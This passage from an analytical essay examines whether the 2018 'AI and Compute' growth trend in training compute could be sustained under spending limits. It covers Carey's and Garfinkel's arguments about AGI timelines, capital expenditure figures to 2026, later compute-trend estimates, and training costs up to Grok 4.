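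The table applies each share to the 2018 economy, keeping Carey's $10 million starting cost and his two rates of price decline. Its last column shows the result if compute doubled every seven months.

| Precedent | Share of GDP | Limit | Years remaining, 3.5-month doubling | Years remaining, 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1947–52 | 4.5% | $900 billion | 5.2–6.3 | 11.4–18.6 |
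| Carey's limit | 1% | $200 billion | 4.5–5.5 | 9.9–16.2 |
| NASA's peak, Berg and Ho | 0.8% | $160 billion | 4.4–5.4 | 9.7–15.8 |
| NASA's peak, from its $4.5 billion budget | 0.55% | $110 billion | 4.3–5.2 | 9.3–15.2 |
| Manhattan and Apollo peaks | 0.4% | $80 billion | 4.1–5.0 | 9.0–14.7 |

Lowering the spending limit to 0.4%, the best-supported figure for a single project, ends the trend only five or six months sooner. If compute doubles every seven months instead, the same cut ends it 11 to 18 months sooner. Carey's mistake about the Manhattan Project therefore matters little at the growth rate he used, but more at slower ones.

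A yearly share of GDP also understates what a government could put behind one run if it bought hardware over several years, because hardware bought in one year still works in the next. Berg and Ho accounted for this by supposing that the government spent $244 billion a year, or 0.8% of 2025 GDP, for three years and trained one model for 100 days on everything it had bought. They estimated that the run would use about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 5,700 times their figure for GPT-4. The total outlay would be $732 billion, but the run would use up no more than about $50 billion of hardware value. On Carey's figures, buying hardware for three years instead of one would extend the trend by six or seven months.

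Historical shares of GDP show what governments chose to spend under particular threats. Nobody in 1942 could have known how much the US government would be willing to spend on the Manhattan Project. The first estimate was about $148 million, and the final cost was $2.2 billion, about 15 times as much. In 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls essentially a "blank check" for a project they knew almost nothing about.

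### If AI pays for its own growth

The calculations so far hold spending limits constant while costs rise towards them, which is the assumption most open to attack. OpenAI expected companies to buy larger fleets "if sufficient economic incentive exists", and the runs themselves could create that incentive. If a larger run produces a more useful system, revenue from customers, or investors' hope of it, can pay for the next run. The continued growth in compute would then have made a limit based on 2017 budgets out of date.

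AI companies have since earned substantial revenue. In October 2025, Williams reported that OpenAI expected $13 billion in revenue that year, growing roughly threefold annually, and that its rival Anthropic was approaching $7 billion in annualized revenue. Both were still losing billions of dollars a year, so investors were funding part of the growth in advance.

A rising limit is easy to add to the calculation. Its yearly growth, in factors of ten, comes off the growth of cost, and the years remaining lengthen accordingly. For a company that starts with a limit of $20 billion and sees compute double every 3.5 months:

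| Growth of the limit | Years remaining |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5–4.2 |
| 1.4-fold a year (the five firms' capital expenditure, 2020 to 2026) | 4.1–5.2 |
| 1.7-fold a year (the same firms since 2023) | 4.6–6.0 |
| Threefold a year (OpenAI's revenue) | 7.0–10.8 |
| Six- to ninefold a year (the cost of the largest run) | No end |

The objection is serious because Carey's window would have more than doubled if the amount companies could spend on a run had grown as fast as OpenAI's revenue. But revenue can grow that fast when it starts near zero, and Amazon and Google were already very large by 2017. Their spending has grown much more slowly, at a pace that would lengthen the window by between eight months and a little under two years.

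The objection also does not remove Carey's condition that output must grow tenfold every year for the trend to last much longer than a decade, because no buyer can spend more than the economy produces, however profitable AI becomes. On the trend, a run would cost the entire 2018 output of the United States, about $20 trillion, only 6.6 to 8.1 years after the start. Raising the limit from 1% to 100% of GDP adds just two factors of ten, or 2.1 to 2.6 years.

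This settles whether the trend must end but leaves the date uncertain by several years. A company has more room to increase spending than the government does, since the whole economy is about 1,000 times $20 billion. If compute doubles every 3.5 months, spending would take 3.2 to 3.8 years to grow by that much. In principle, profitable AI could let firms use some of that room.

### The limits against the spending of 2025 and 2026

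They have used some of it. The five companies' capital expenditure was about $97 billion in 2020 and has since grown roughly eightfold:

| Year | Capital expenditure of the five | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $241 billion | 0.82% |
| 2025 | over $400 billion | 1.4% |
| 2026 (projected) | over $800 billion | about 2.6% |

The 2024 figures are from Williams, and the dollar amounts for 2020, 2025 and 2026 are from Van Nieuwerburgh. The 2025 share is from *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, a 2026 note by Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. The 2026 share is the projected spending divided by $30.5 trillion, the GDP implied by Berg and Ho's figures. GDP growth since 2025 would make this share slightly smaller.

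Plans for 2026 have also risen during the year. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend more than $630 billion. By the end of October their guidance totaled $720 billion to $740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which counted over $210 billion of spending in the third quarter alone. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, nearly ten times its 2017 research budget, and Google planned $195 billion to $205 billion, about 12 times its 2017 research budget. Amazon's figure exceeds the $200 billion that Carey thought the United States government could manage, although 1% of GDP has since grown to about $300 billion.

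These sums make both limits look low as measures of what the economy can finance. Private companies' spending passed the Manhattan Project's share of GDP by 2024 at the latest, in peacetime, and may stay far above it. Slok reported a consensus forecast of about 3% of GDP a year from 2027 to 2029. Van Nieuwerburgh calculated that completing the planned American data centres would take an average of 3.6% a year from 2025 to 2032, and considered this larger than the railway boom. Williams, however, cited an estimate that railway investment peaked at about 6% in the 1880s. The two claims may be compatible, because a peak year can be that far above an average over many years. On either account, 1% of GDP is well within what investors have paid for new infrastructure.

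These figures do not show that anyone has spent $20 billion on a training run. Capital expenditure also pays for warehouses and for the servers behind Google's search engine, and Williams estimated that only 70% to 75% of the five companies' total went to the United States. The shares of GDP in the table therefore overstate the domestic effort. Much of the new equipment serves customers, and all of it will last for several years and is divided among competing companies. Berg and Ho estimated in 2025 that putting the country's AI chips under one organisation would have given the largest project four to five times as much compute, so most of the industry's spending lay outside any single project.

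Comparing research budgets with capital expenditure also exaggerates the change since 2017, because the companies were already buying data centres then. But they have since built individual sites that cost more than Carey's limit for a whole company, and they can use these sites for training whenever they choose. The most a company can pay for hardware has clearly risen about tenfold. Capital expenditure does not show how much of that hardware a company would use for one run.

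The original trend could not have lasted until 2026 even if a single training run could have used all $800 billion that the five companies were due to spend that year. Starting from $10 million in July 2018, with compute doubling every 3.5 months, the cost of the largest run would have reached $800 billion between September 2023 and October 2024, more than a year before the companies began to spend that money.

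## What the spending limit was taken to mean for AI timelines

Carey and the people who answered him agreed that the trend could not last long, but disagreed about what a short period of very fast growth meant for the arrival of advanced AI. Brockman had used the trend to argue that artificial general intelligence might be near. Many people agreed, reasoning that if compute was growing faster than anyone had realised, powerful systems must be closer than they seemed. Some writers concluded from the same numbers that such systems were further away than they seemed.

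### Garfinkel's case for slower progress

In December 2018, AI Impacts published a second guest post on the trend, *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* by Ben Garfinkel. Like Carey, Garfinkel was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Garfinkel (2018) argued that people could just as easily take OpenAI's data as evidence that advanced AI was further away.

If people had underestimated how fast compute was growing, he reasoned, they had overestimated how much progress each increase in compute produced. Someone who had followed AI from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero and assumed that compute was doubling every 18 months, as in Moore's law, would have credited the progress to a 12-fold increase in compute, or about one factor of ten. The real increase was five and a half factors of ten. If progress is roughly proportional to the number of factors of ten, each one had produced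 about a fifth of the progress this observer supposed.

People had also overestimated how long the growth could last, and here Garfinkel relied on Carey.

He then supposed, as OpenAI did, that growing compute was one of the main causes of progress in AI. In that case, barring some major change, progress would slow fairly soon, and people would be disappointed by how far AI had got by then. With Carey's inputs, a company starting from a $10 million run could increase compute by about 3.6 to 4.4 factors of ten before reaching its limit, which is less than the increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. After that, compute would grow only as fast as prices fell.

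Garfinkel considered this something like the default reading, because people nearly always treat fast-growing inputs in other sciences as a bad sign. He cited "Eroom's law" ("Moore" spelled backwards), the observation that drug companies have developed new drugs at a steady rate despite exponentially growing research budgets and much better tools. He also cited *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2018 paper by Bloom and colleagues that reaches similarly pessimistic conclusions about agriculture and semiconductor manufacturing. He argued that anyone who wanted to treat AI differently needed a clear and compelling reason, though he allowed that such reasons might exist.

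The comparison with drug development is a good reason for caution, but it can't show that returns in AI were low. A drug company can divide its number of approved drugs by its spending, whereas in 2018 there was no agreed measure of AI progress. Part of the growth in AI training compute also came from researchers learning to use more machines at once, rather than needing more machines to get the same result. But that kind of catching up happens only once, which supports Garfinkel's point that the growth could not last.

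He also noted that OpenAI's data covered only the best-funded projects, which weakens both readings. Those projects matter a great deal if progress depends on what the single richest team can do, but much less if it depends on the computing power available to a typical talented researcher. The transformer took a tiny fraction of AlphaGo Zero's compute, which suggests that progress did not depend only on the richest teams' budgets.

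### The threshold argument

Garfinkel also set out the best case he could see for the opposite view. It has three steps:

- (a) Estimate the least computing power that could do what a human brain does, using evidence that has nothing to do with current returns on compute.
- (b) Show that this much compute will become available before the growth runs out.
- (c) Argue that having it would be nearly enough to train, quickly, systems that can do a large share of what people can do.

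If all three steps hold, OpenAI's data imply that advanced AI will arrive sooner, because compute reaches the threshold earlier, in five years instead of ten in Garfinkel's illustration. But he thought it very difficult to make all three steps convincing at once. Even if someone did, he argued, the data alone should not make anyone much more confident that general AI was near. They should only lead people who already thought it was near to expect it sooner.

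Garfinkel's illustration makes the effect look smaller than it could be. Carey's middle estimate of the compute needed to match a human upbringing is about 3.5 orders of magnitude above AlphaGo Zero. With flat budgets and prices falling at Carey's two rates, reaching that amount would have taken 14 to 43 years. With compute doubling every 3.4 months, it would take a little over three years. Someone who had assumed flat budgets, and who gave step (c) even a modest chance of being right, would have had reason to raise their odds of near-term AI considerably. Garfinkel's conclusion therefore depends mostly on how little weight one gives to step (c).

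### Carey's milestones

Five months earlier, Carey had worked out much of what steps (a) and (b) require. He compared the trend with three amounts of compute that might be relevant to AGI.

The human-childhood milestone is the compute needed to simulate a brain for 18 years. Carey reasoned that an AI with that much compute, a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's, similar built-in knowledge and similar data should learn to solve about as wide a range of problems as an 18-year-old can. AI Impacts had collected estimates of the compute needed to simulate a brain, which range from 3 × 10^13 operations a second, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, to 10^25 for simulating the metabolome, the chemistry inside the cells. The median is 10^18, roughly what a simulation needs if it uses the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a standard model of how a neuron fires.

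Carey's AlphaGo Zero-games milestone addresses the objection that AI systems learn more slowly than people. AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to surpass the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. A person playing nonstop at an hour a game would need 285 years to play that many, which Carey rounded to 300. He asked what it would cost to simulate a brain for that long.

The brain-evolution milestone is the compute needed to simulate the evolution of nervous systems. The estimate follows a 2012 paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom and assumes 10^25 neurons running for a billion years, with each neuron taking between one and 10^10 operations per second to simulate.

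The compute figures in the table below are Carey's, with slightly less rounding. The years are calculated from his inputs and show how long training compute would take to grow from AlphaGo Zero's level to each milestone if it doubled every 3.5 months.

| Milestone | Petaflop/s-days | Years on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood, Moravec's estimate | 200 | already passed |
| Childhood, median estimate | 6.6 million | 3.4 |
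| Go games, median estimate | 104 million | 4.6 |
| Childhood, metabolome | 6.6 × 10^13 | 10.2 |
| Evolution, simplest neurons | 3.7 × 10^21 | 17.7 |
| Evolution, most detailed neurons | 3.7 × 10^31 | 27 |

Carey concluded that the trend would pass some versions of the childhood and Go-games milestones before spending reached its limit. AlphaGo Zero's training had already used more compute than the childhood milestone needs on Moravec's estimate, and the trend would pass the median version within 3.5 years. It would not reach the metabolome versions or the evolution milestone, which was further away. Even the lowest estimate for simulating evolution was more than 400 million times the compute of the largest run in Carey's corrected range. Closing that gap through falling prices alone would take between 35 and 100 years.

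The median childhood milestone is closer to a company's spending limit than Carey's post suggests. In his published figures, the smallest run at which a company would hit its limit was twice the size of the milestone. With his third footnote corrected, that run is only about 10% larger than the milestone if prices fall slowly, and about six times larger if they fall quickly. The Go-games milestone, at 4.6 years, is beyond a company's corrected range of 3.5 to 4.2 years and near the start of the government's range of 4.5 to 5.5 years.

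Another error in the footnotes has the opposite effect. Carey wrote that 10^11 neurons at 1.2 million operations a second each come to 10^18, but the product is 1.2 × 10^17. Using the correct figure lowers the childhood milestone to about 790,000 petaflop/s-days and brings it forward by about 11 months. The median of the collected estimates doesn't depend on this multiplication. But neither correction matters much, because those estimates span nearly 12 orders of magnitude, which is the weakness Garfinkel saw in step (a).

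Carey was unsure which milestone mattered for AGI. He guessed that AGI would be easier than simulating evolution, because human designers would supply most of the learning algorithm using little compute. He thought AGI could come before or after the Go-games milestone. It could come later because general intelligence should need more examples than one board game does. But the milestone may also overestimate the compute needed. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of how people play, and the original AlphaGo, which learned from human games, needed only about a tenth as many games. Simulating a brain may also use far more computation than the brain's own thinking requires.

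He ended with a simpler test, which was whether AGI is as close to AlphaGo Zero as AlphaGo Zero was to AlexNet. Anyone who thinks AGI is further away than that should expect it to take more than six years. His spending limits make the test stricter than he pointed out, because a company could not pay for a second 300,000-fold increase, and a government could do so only if prices fell at the faster of his two rates. Anyone who answers no should therefore expect the money to run out before compute has grown enough for AGI.

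### Two ways of forecasting

Rohin Shah, who wrote a weekly newsletter on AI safety research, traced the disagreement to different forecasting methods (Shah 2018, *Alignment Newsletter 38*). Some people, Shah wrote, think AGI needs a fixed amount of compute, which they estimate without looking at current AI, for example from the brain. Faster growth in compute should shorten their timelines. Others extrapolate from how quickly AI is improving. Compute isn't part of their model, so to a first approximation the data should not change their timelines. To a second approximation, the data should lengthen them, for Garfinkel's reasons.

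Whether the spending limit shortens or lengthens AI timelines depends on what a person believed beforehand. Under the threshold method, a few years of fast growth can only bring the date forward compared with flat budgets. For someone who expected the trend to continue indefinitely, the limit pushes the date back for any threshold beyond it. This explains why Carey and Garfinkel could agree on the numbers and still draw different lessons from them.

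Both methods leave open how much compute matters. In the same issue, Shah summarised an argument by a writer called Kythe that compute might not be what drives AI progress, because researchers did not act as if they were short of it. They often ignored known ways of training faster that needed only some engineering, and they still tuned their systems by trying every combination of settings. If Kythe was right, the end of the trend would slow progress much less than Garfinkel expected. Shah was not persuaded. He thought this behaviour mostly reflected academics' belief that progress needs new ideas. He also pointed out that the standard image-recognition test, by then essentially solved, took four orders of magnitude less compute than AlphaGo, so having compute to spare on it is weak evidence about unsolved problems.

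### Capability as compute times algorithms

In March 2019, *On AI and Compute* took up Garfinkel's argument as well as Carey's. The essayist wrote the relationship as an equation:

capability = compute × algorithms

Here "algorithms" means how effectively a system uses its compute, and human-level AI arrives when capability reaches the level of a human brain. OpenAI had shown that compute was much larger than people thought, so the estimate of capability, algorithms or both had to change. The essayist's first reaction was to raise the estimate of capability. Garfinkel in effect held capability fixed and lowered the estimate of algorithms. The essayist accepted this as the default but left some room to raise the estimate of capability too, because nobody could observe capability very precisely.

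But the essayist denied that worse algorithms meant a later date for human-level AI, because compute might pass the brain's level before the trend ended. The essay estimated that the trend would end for companies in about two and a half years, in the autumn of 2021. This follows from subtracting the roughly 18 months since AlphaGo Zero from Carey's 3.5 to 4.5 years. Lacking data, the essayist assumed that the largest runs had kept to the trend in those 18 months. According to *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a 2021 forum post, the trend had actually ended at about the time OpenAI announced it.

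The essayist also thought Carey's brain estimates were too high, because they measured the computation needed to simulate a physical brain, when only the brain's useful computation mattered. The essayist preferred Moravec's 10^13 operations a second and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 10^16, which both came from comparing brain regions with software that does a similar job. At 10^16, an 18-year run needs about 10^25 FLOP, roughly 100 times AlphaGo Zero's training compute. The trend would reach that in late 2019, for about $700 million, and would reach the 300-year equivalent about 14 months later.

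Rounding in the essay makes the target look further off than it was. Eighteen years at 10^16 operations a second comes to 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 35 times AlphaGo Zero. The trend implied a run of that size by about April 2019, a month after the date of the essay's calculation. The essayist expected an 18-year run within five years even if growth slowed. After that, there would be enough hardware and progress would depend on better algorithms, while falling prices slowly let more actors compete. The essayist conceded that the wait for hardware could instead last many decades if the brain's computation were more than a couple of factors of ten above the estimate.

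### What the commenters objected to

The most useful exchange under the essay was about whether anyone could measure AI capability. One commenter asked whether Garfinkel would be right if a known test result meant human-level AI had arrived, and if that result was better evidence than the brain's computation. The essayist said yes, as long as researchers had already known roughly how far AI was from that result and how fast it was closing in. The two sides therefore disagreed more about whether people in 2018 had a reliable sense of AI progress than about compute. The commenter thought researchers' impressions were a weak forecast, but trusted them more than timelines based on compute alone.

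Another commenter doubted that "revising algorithms downward" meant anything, since the rate at which capability rises with compute is little evidence of how good today's algorithms are. The objection holds in practice, because the equation has no units for capability and algorithms were improving over the same years as compute. Taken literally, though, the equation does make the algorithms term exactly equal to that rate.

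Several objections concerned the milestones. One commenter argued that a brain's 18 years are comparable to a single training run, but machine learning also uses a great deal of compute to search for the right design. The commenter believed that AlphaZero's short run from beginner to superhuman play took much less compute than the search that preceded it. By this argument, the 18-year and 300-year milestones are too low, and evolution is the only safe upper bound. Another commenter argued that the figures should be smaller because people spend only a fraction of their time learning.

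The essayist had estimated that AlphaZero was comparable to a blackbird in compute. A reader replied that blackbirds seemed far more impressive, since they cope with the real world without millions of practice games. This difference could mean that the algorithms were poor, as Garfinkel's argument implies, or that the estimate of the blackbird's computation was wrong.

When Garfinkel's post, *Reinterpreting AI and Compute*, appeared on a forum, one reader commented that the price of compute depends on how much people invest in it. The reader had heard a rule of thumb that chip prices fall by about half with each tenfold increase in production, and added that heavy demand encourages companies to design specialised chips. If that rule had applied in full to the largest training runs, a company could have stayed on the trend for 5.2 to 7 years instead of 3.5 to 4.2. This estimate is generous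 because the rule concerns total chip production, and the largest runs in 2018 used only a small part of it.

The same reader also estimated what human-level AI might cost. Nvidia's DGX-2, which did 2 × 10^15 operations a second, sold for about $400,000. Five hundred of them would match the median estimate for the brain and cost $200 million, or $400 million with a building and electricity. The reader then assumed a thousand attempts, each taking a year of training. Running them all within one year would cost $400 billion, twice Carey's limit for the United States government. If prices fell tenfold over the next decade, the total would be $40 billion, which a company could spread over ten years at $4 billion a year. The thousand attempts are a guess, but Carey's calculation leaves out the possibility that finding the right design takes many runs, in which case being able to afford just one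 may not be enough.

### Pesenti and a nearer limit

Garfinkel and Carey estimated what companies could pay from outside the industry. In July 2019 Jérôme Pesenti, Facebook's vice-president in charge of AI, described the limit from the inside. At a conference, he cited OpenAI's tenfold yearly growth and said the problem was keeping him up at night. According to VentureBeat's *Facebook VP* (2019), he said there was a limit to what companies like Facebook and Google could afford for one experiment, and "we are reaching that already."

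Pesenti named no sum, but the limit he described was much lower than Carey's $20 billion. A run that followed the trend from AlphaGo Zero would have cost between $60 million and $440 million by that month, depending on when the counting starts and how fast prices fell. A limit of $200 million, a hundredth of Carey's, would have stopped the trend between March and June 2019, counting from AlphaGo Zero's announcement. Amazon and Google could plainly have spent more than that, so Pesenti was probably describing what a research department could justify to its company.

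Pesenti told the audience that Facebook still saw gains from adding compute and would keep adding it, but more slowly, because "you cannot keep pace with 10 times a year." In his view, further progress would have to come from better software and making hardware and software work together more efficiently. VentureBeat gave the example of Pluribus, a poker program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University that could take on top professionals and had cost about $150 in cloud computing to train.

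## What the largest training runs used and cost after 2018

The largest runs had already stopped growing tenfold a year when Pesenti warned that companies could not sustain that rate. At the end of 2019, the record for training compute was barely higher than when AlphaGo Zero set it in October 2017, although 26 months of doubling every 3.4 months would have raised it about 200-fold. The trend ended while the largest runs still cost a tiny fraction of the spending limits Carey had used to calculate when it would become unaffordable.

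### Three flat years

In spring 2021, Alex Lyzhov's *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* added the most ambitious recent experiments he could find to OpenAI's chart. He counted around ten doublings of the training compute record between 2015 and 2018, and less than one between 2018 and 2021.

The largest training run when he wrote was for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI published in May 2020. It took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly twice AlphaGo Zero's 1,860 petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 came out 31 months after AlphaGo Zero, long enough for a little over nine doublings at 3.4 months each. A run on that trend would have used about 590 times AlphaGo Zero's compute, which is 300 times what GPT-3 used.

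Lyzhov put GPT-3's cost at $5 million to $12 million. He estimated that a run on the trend line in 2021 would need about 100 times as much compute and cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. He didn't explain how he got the factor of 100, which looks much too low. Extending the trend from AlphaGo Zero to April 2021 gives a run with more than 2,000 times GPT-3's compute, which would cost $10 billion to $30 billion at GPT-3's price. Carey's $20 billion limit for companies is in the middle of that range, and his corrected formula, counting from AlphaGo Zero's announcement, has companies reaching it at about that date. His arithmetic about affordability therefore looks sound, though nobody came close to testing it.

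Readers disputed Lyzhov's estimate of 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP for training AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II. A commenter cited an earlier calculation of 2.4 × 10^24, which would have roughly fit the trend. That calculation assumed 600 agents training in parallel for 14 days, whereas Lyzhov assumed 12 agents for 44 days. He replied that DeepMind had trained the 600 one after another, and that his own inputs came from its later paper in Nature. Another reader noticed that he had confused TPU chips with TPU boards, which carry several chips each, and cut the figure to 6 × 10^22. Epoch AI now lists 1.1 × 10^23. Apart from the 600-agent calculation, all of these estimates are within a factor of three of AlphaGo Zero's compute, so they still support a plateau.

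### Why larger data sets gave slower trends

Lyzhov had only a handful of new data points. Heim (2021), in *Transformative AI and Compute*, used 57 systems, 28 of them newer than any in OpenAI's analysis, and found a doubling time of 6.2 months between 2012 and mid-2021. Over the period OpenAI had studied, Heim's larger set gave 3.6 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. The doubling time lengthened mainly because Heim's data covered more years, in which only AlphaStar, GPT-3 and Google's chatbot Meena used more compute than AlphaGo Zero.

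*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) re-estimated the doubling time using a dataset of 123 systems. For 2012 to 2017, it used 31 systems, twice as many as OpenAI, and found a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months. OpenAI's 3.4-month estimate was therefore reasonable for the period it covered, but even 31 systems give only a rough estimate of the growth rate.

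Sevilla and colleagues divided the history of training compute into three eras. Compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010, and about every six months after that, as deep learning took hold. In late 2015, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo, companies began training a few systems that used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as the ordinary trend. Compute for these large-scale systems doubled about every ten months, while compute for ordinary systems kept doubling about every six.

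A one-time jump in compute from ordinary to flagship projects accounts for much of OpenAI's steep trend line. OpenAI fitted one slope to a period that began with ordinary projects and ended with flagship ones, and a line fitted across such a jump is steeper than the trend on either side of it. If ordinary compute doubled every 5.7 months, it would have grown about 1,700-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. A single jump of about 190-fold, which is within the range Sevilla and colleagues give, accounts for the rest of the 320,000-fold increase. A company can decide once to spend 200 times the usual amount on a flagship project, but that is no reason to expect it to do so again two years later, as anyone extrapolating the trend in effect assumed.

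The division into large-scale and ordinary systems is partly subjective. Sevilla and colleagues sorted the systems by eye, then chose a statistical cutoff that reproduced the sorting, and they say they are not confident in it. Their ten-month doubling time is based on 16 systems and has an interval of 7.7 to 17.1 months. Moving the cutoff changes it by only a month or so. The choice of start date for the deep-learning era matters even less, with 2010 giving a doubling time of 5.6 months and 2012 giving 5.7.

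The choice of outliers makes more difference. In 2024 Epoch AI, with three times as many estimates, looked at systems that were among the ten largest when they appeared. Their compute grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, but a trend line that bends around 2018 fitted much better. After the bend, growth was 4.2-fold a year without AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master, and 3.3-fold with them. Epoch AI preferred to leave both out as unrepresentative of modern machine learning, and recommended "4-5x/year" as a summary. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives the newest figure, which is fivefold growth a year for leading language models since 2020.

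The table puts these estimates side by side, with Epoch AI's yearly multiples converted into doubling times where necessary.

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 15 systems | 2012–2017 | 3.4 |
| Heim | 2012–2017 | 3.6 |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 31 systems | 2012–2017 | 3.7 |
| Heim | 2012–mid-2021 | 6.2 |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all systems | 2012–early 2022 | 5.7 |
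| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale only | late 2015–early 2022 | 9.9 |
| Epoch AI, ten largest, without AlphaGo systems | 2018–May 2024 | 5.8 |
| Epoch AI, ten largest, with AlphaGo systems | 2018–May 2024 | 7.0 |
| Epoch AI, leading language models | 2020–2026 | 5.2 |

With a doubling time of 5.2 months and his other inputs unchanged, Carey's formula implies that a company would reach its spending limit in 5.4 to 7.4 years and the government in 7 to 9.7 years. Those periods would start when growth resumed, not in 2018.

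### AlphaGo Zero's shrinking estimate

The plateau depends heavily on the estimate for AlphaGo Zero, which Epoch AI has since revised. Its current table lists the system at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 250 times less than the 1.6 × 10^23 implied by OpenAI's count. The most likely reason is that the new figure leaves out the practice games, because Epoch AI said in 2024 that simulating games took most of the AlphaGo systems' compute.

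With the new figure, compute doubled only every 5.8 months from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. The largest training run of the period becomes Google's translation system of September 2016, at 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, and the doubling time from AlexNet to that system is 3.5 months. The fast trend therefore still holds, but its top end now depends on the system whose compute OpenAI had scaled up by a guessed factor of about 32. The flat period now runs from September 2016 to May 2018, when an image-recognition network became the first system in the table to exceed the translation system, using 8.7 × 10^21 FLOP. From then to GPT-3, compute doubled every 4.8 months, which is slower than the trend.

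The larger figure for AlphaGo Zero is the right one for calculating spending, because DeepMind needed thousands of chips to play the self-play games, and those chips cost as much as chips used for anything else. The smaller figure may better indicate how much compute goes into the learning itself.

### From AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4

The largest known training run is that of Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The next table compares it with three earlier systems. The fourth column shows how much compute a run on the same date would have needed to match the 3.4-month trend, counting from AlphaGo Zero.

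| System | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Run on the trend (FLOP) | Doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^23 | |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 9.5 × 10^25 | 32 months |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 8.9 × 10^28 | 5.5 months |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^31 | 6.1 months |

Training compute rose about 3,100-fold in the 93 months from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, doubling every eight months. Using Epoch AI's lower figure for AlphaGo Zero, the doubling time is 4.7 months, and from GPT-3 to Grok 4 it is 5.8 months. All three rates are much slower than OpenAI's 3.4-month trend. A training run that matched that trend in July 2025 would have cost about $25 trillion at Grok 4's price per operation, which is most of a year's economic output of the United States.

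Grok 4 used almost as much compute as Carey's median estimate for simulating a human brain through 18 years of childhood, which is 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The uncertainty in both numbers is larger than the gap between them. If the 3.4-month doubling had continued, a training run would have reached Carey's estimate about three and a half years after AlphaGo Zero. xAI came close to it seven years after Carey wrote. Using a similar amount of compute does not make Grok 4 equal to an 18-year-old, because Carey's milestone assumes a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's.

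The delay made the run much cheaper. On Carey's corrected figures, a company would spend its whole $20 billion on its last run on the trend, which would use about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million, about a fortieth as much. If AlphaGo Zero cost $10 million, a dollar bought about 64 times as much training compute in 2025 as in 2017, a tenfold improvement every 4.3 years. That is close to the faster of Carey's two rates. Because AlphaGo Zero's cost is uncertain, a tenfold improvement could have taken anywhere from 3.3 to nearly ten years.

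Estimates for recent systems are less reliable than those OpenAI confirmed with researchers in 2018. Epoch AI based its Grok 4 figure largely on xAI's public statements, which it calls "often vague". Of the 33 models it listed as having probably used at least 10^25 FLOP, it could not estimate a figure for eight, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It estimated others from their test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models whose true figure is known. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked forecasters whether anyone would pass 10^27 FLOP before June 2027, and noted that developers often keep the numbers secret. There are no published estimates for the leading closed models of 2026, so one of them may already have passed that mark, and Grok 4 may no longer be the largest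 run.

### What the runs cost

Carey's inputs imply that the cost of the largest run was rising six- to ninefold a year. Cottier and colleagues measured 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9, using 41 models that were among the ten largest at release. The cost of the same kind of runs at cloud rental rates rose 2.5-fold a year, as did the cost of buying the hardware. Leaving out models trained on Google's TPUs, whose cost outsiders have to guess, raises the 2.4-fold estimate to about threefold.

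The cost of the largest runs has grown faster recently, and Epoch AI now puts the growth at 3.5-fold a year. That fits its other figures: training compute grows fivefold a year, and AI chips have delivered about 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023. The cost of the largest known run rose at a similar rate, about threefold a year, from $40 million for GPT-4 in March 2023 to $490 million for Grok 4 in July 2025.

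The cost of the largest runs did not show this growth in the first years after 2017. Sevilla and colleagues collected outside estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3. By these estimates, the most expensive runs got cheaper while compute stayed about level. If Carey's estimate of $3 million for AlphaGo Zero's final run is used instead, GPT-3 was slightly more expensive. Either way, the cost of the record run hardly grew in two and a half years, whereas Carey's inputs implied a rise of at least 100-fold.

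If the cost of the largest run grows 2.4-fold a year, it takes about 8.7 years to rise from $10 million to $20 billion, or seven to 11 years across the interval. Counting from Carey's post, a company would reach Carey's limit in spring 2027. But on that path the largest run of July 2025 would have cost $4.6 billion, nine times the estimate for Grok 4. Starting from either GPT-3's $4.6 million in 2020 or Grok 4's $490 million in 2025, costs growing at the same rate would reach $20 billion in late 2029. If they grew 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4, they would reach it in mid-2028.

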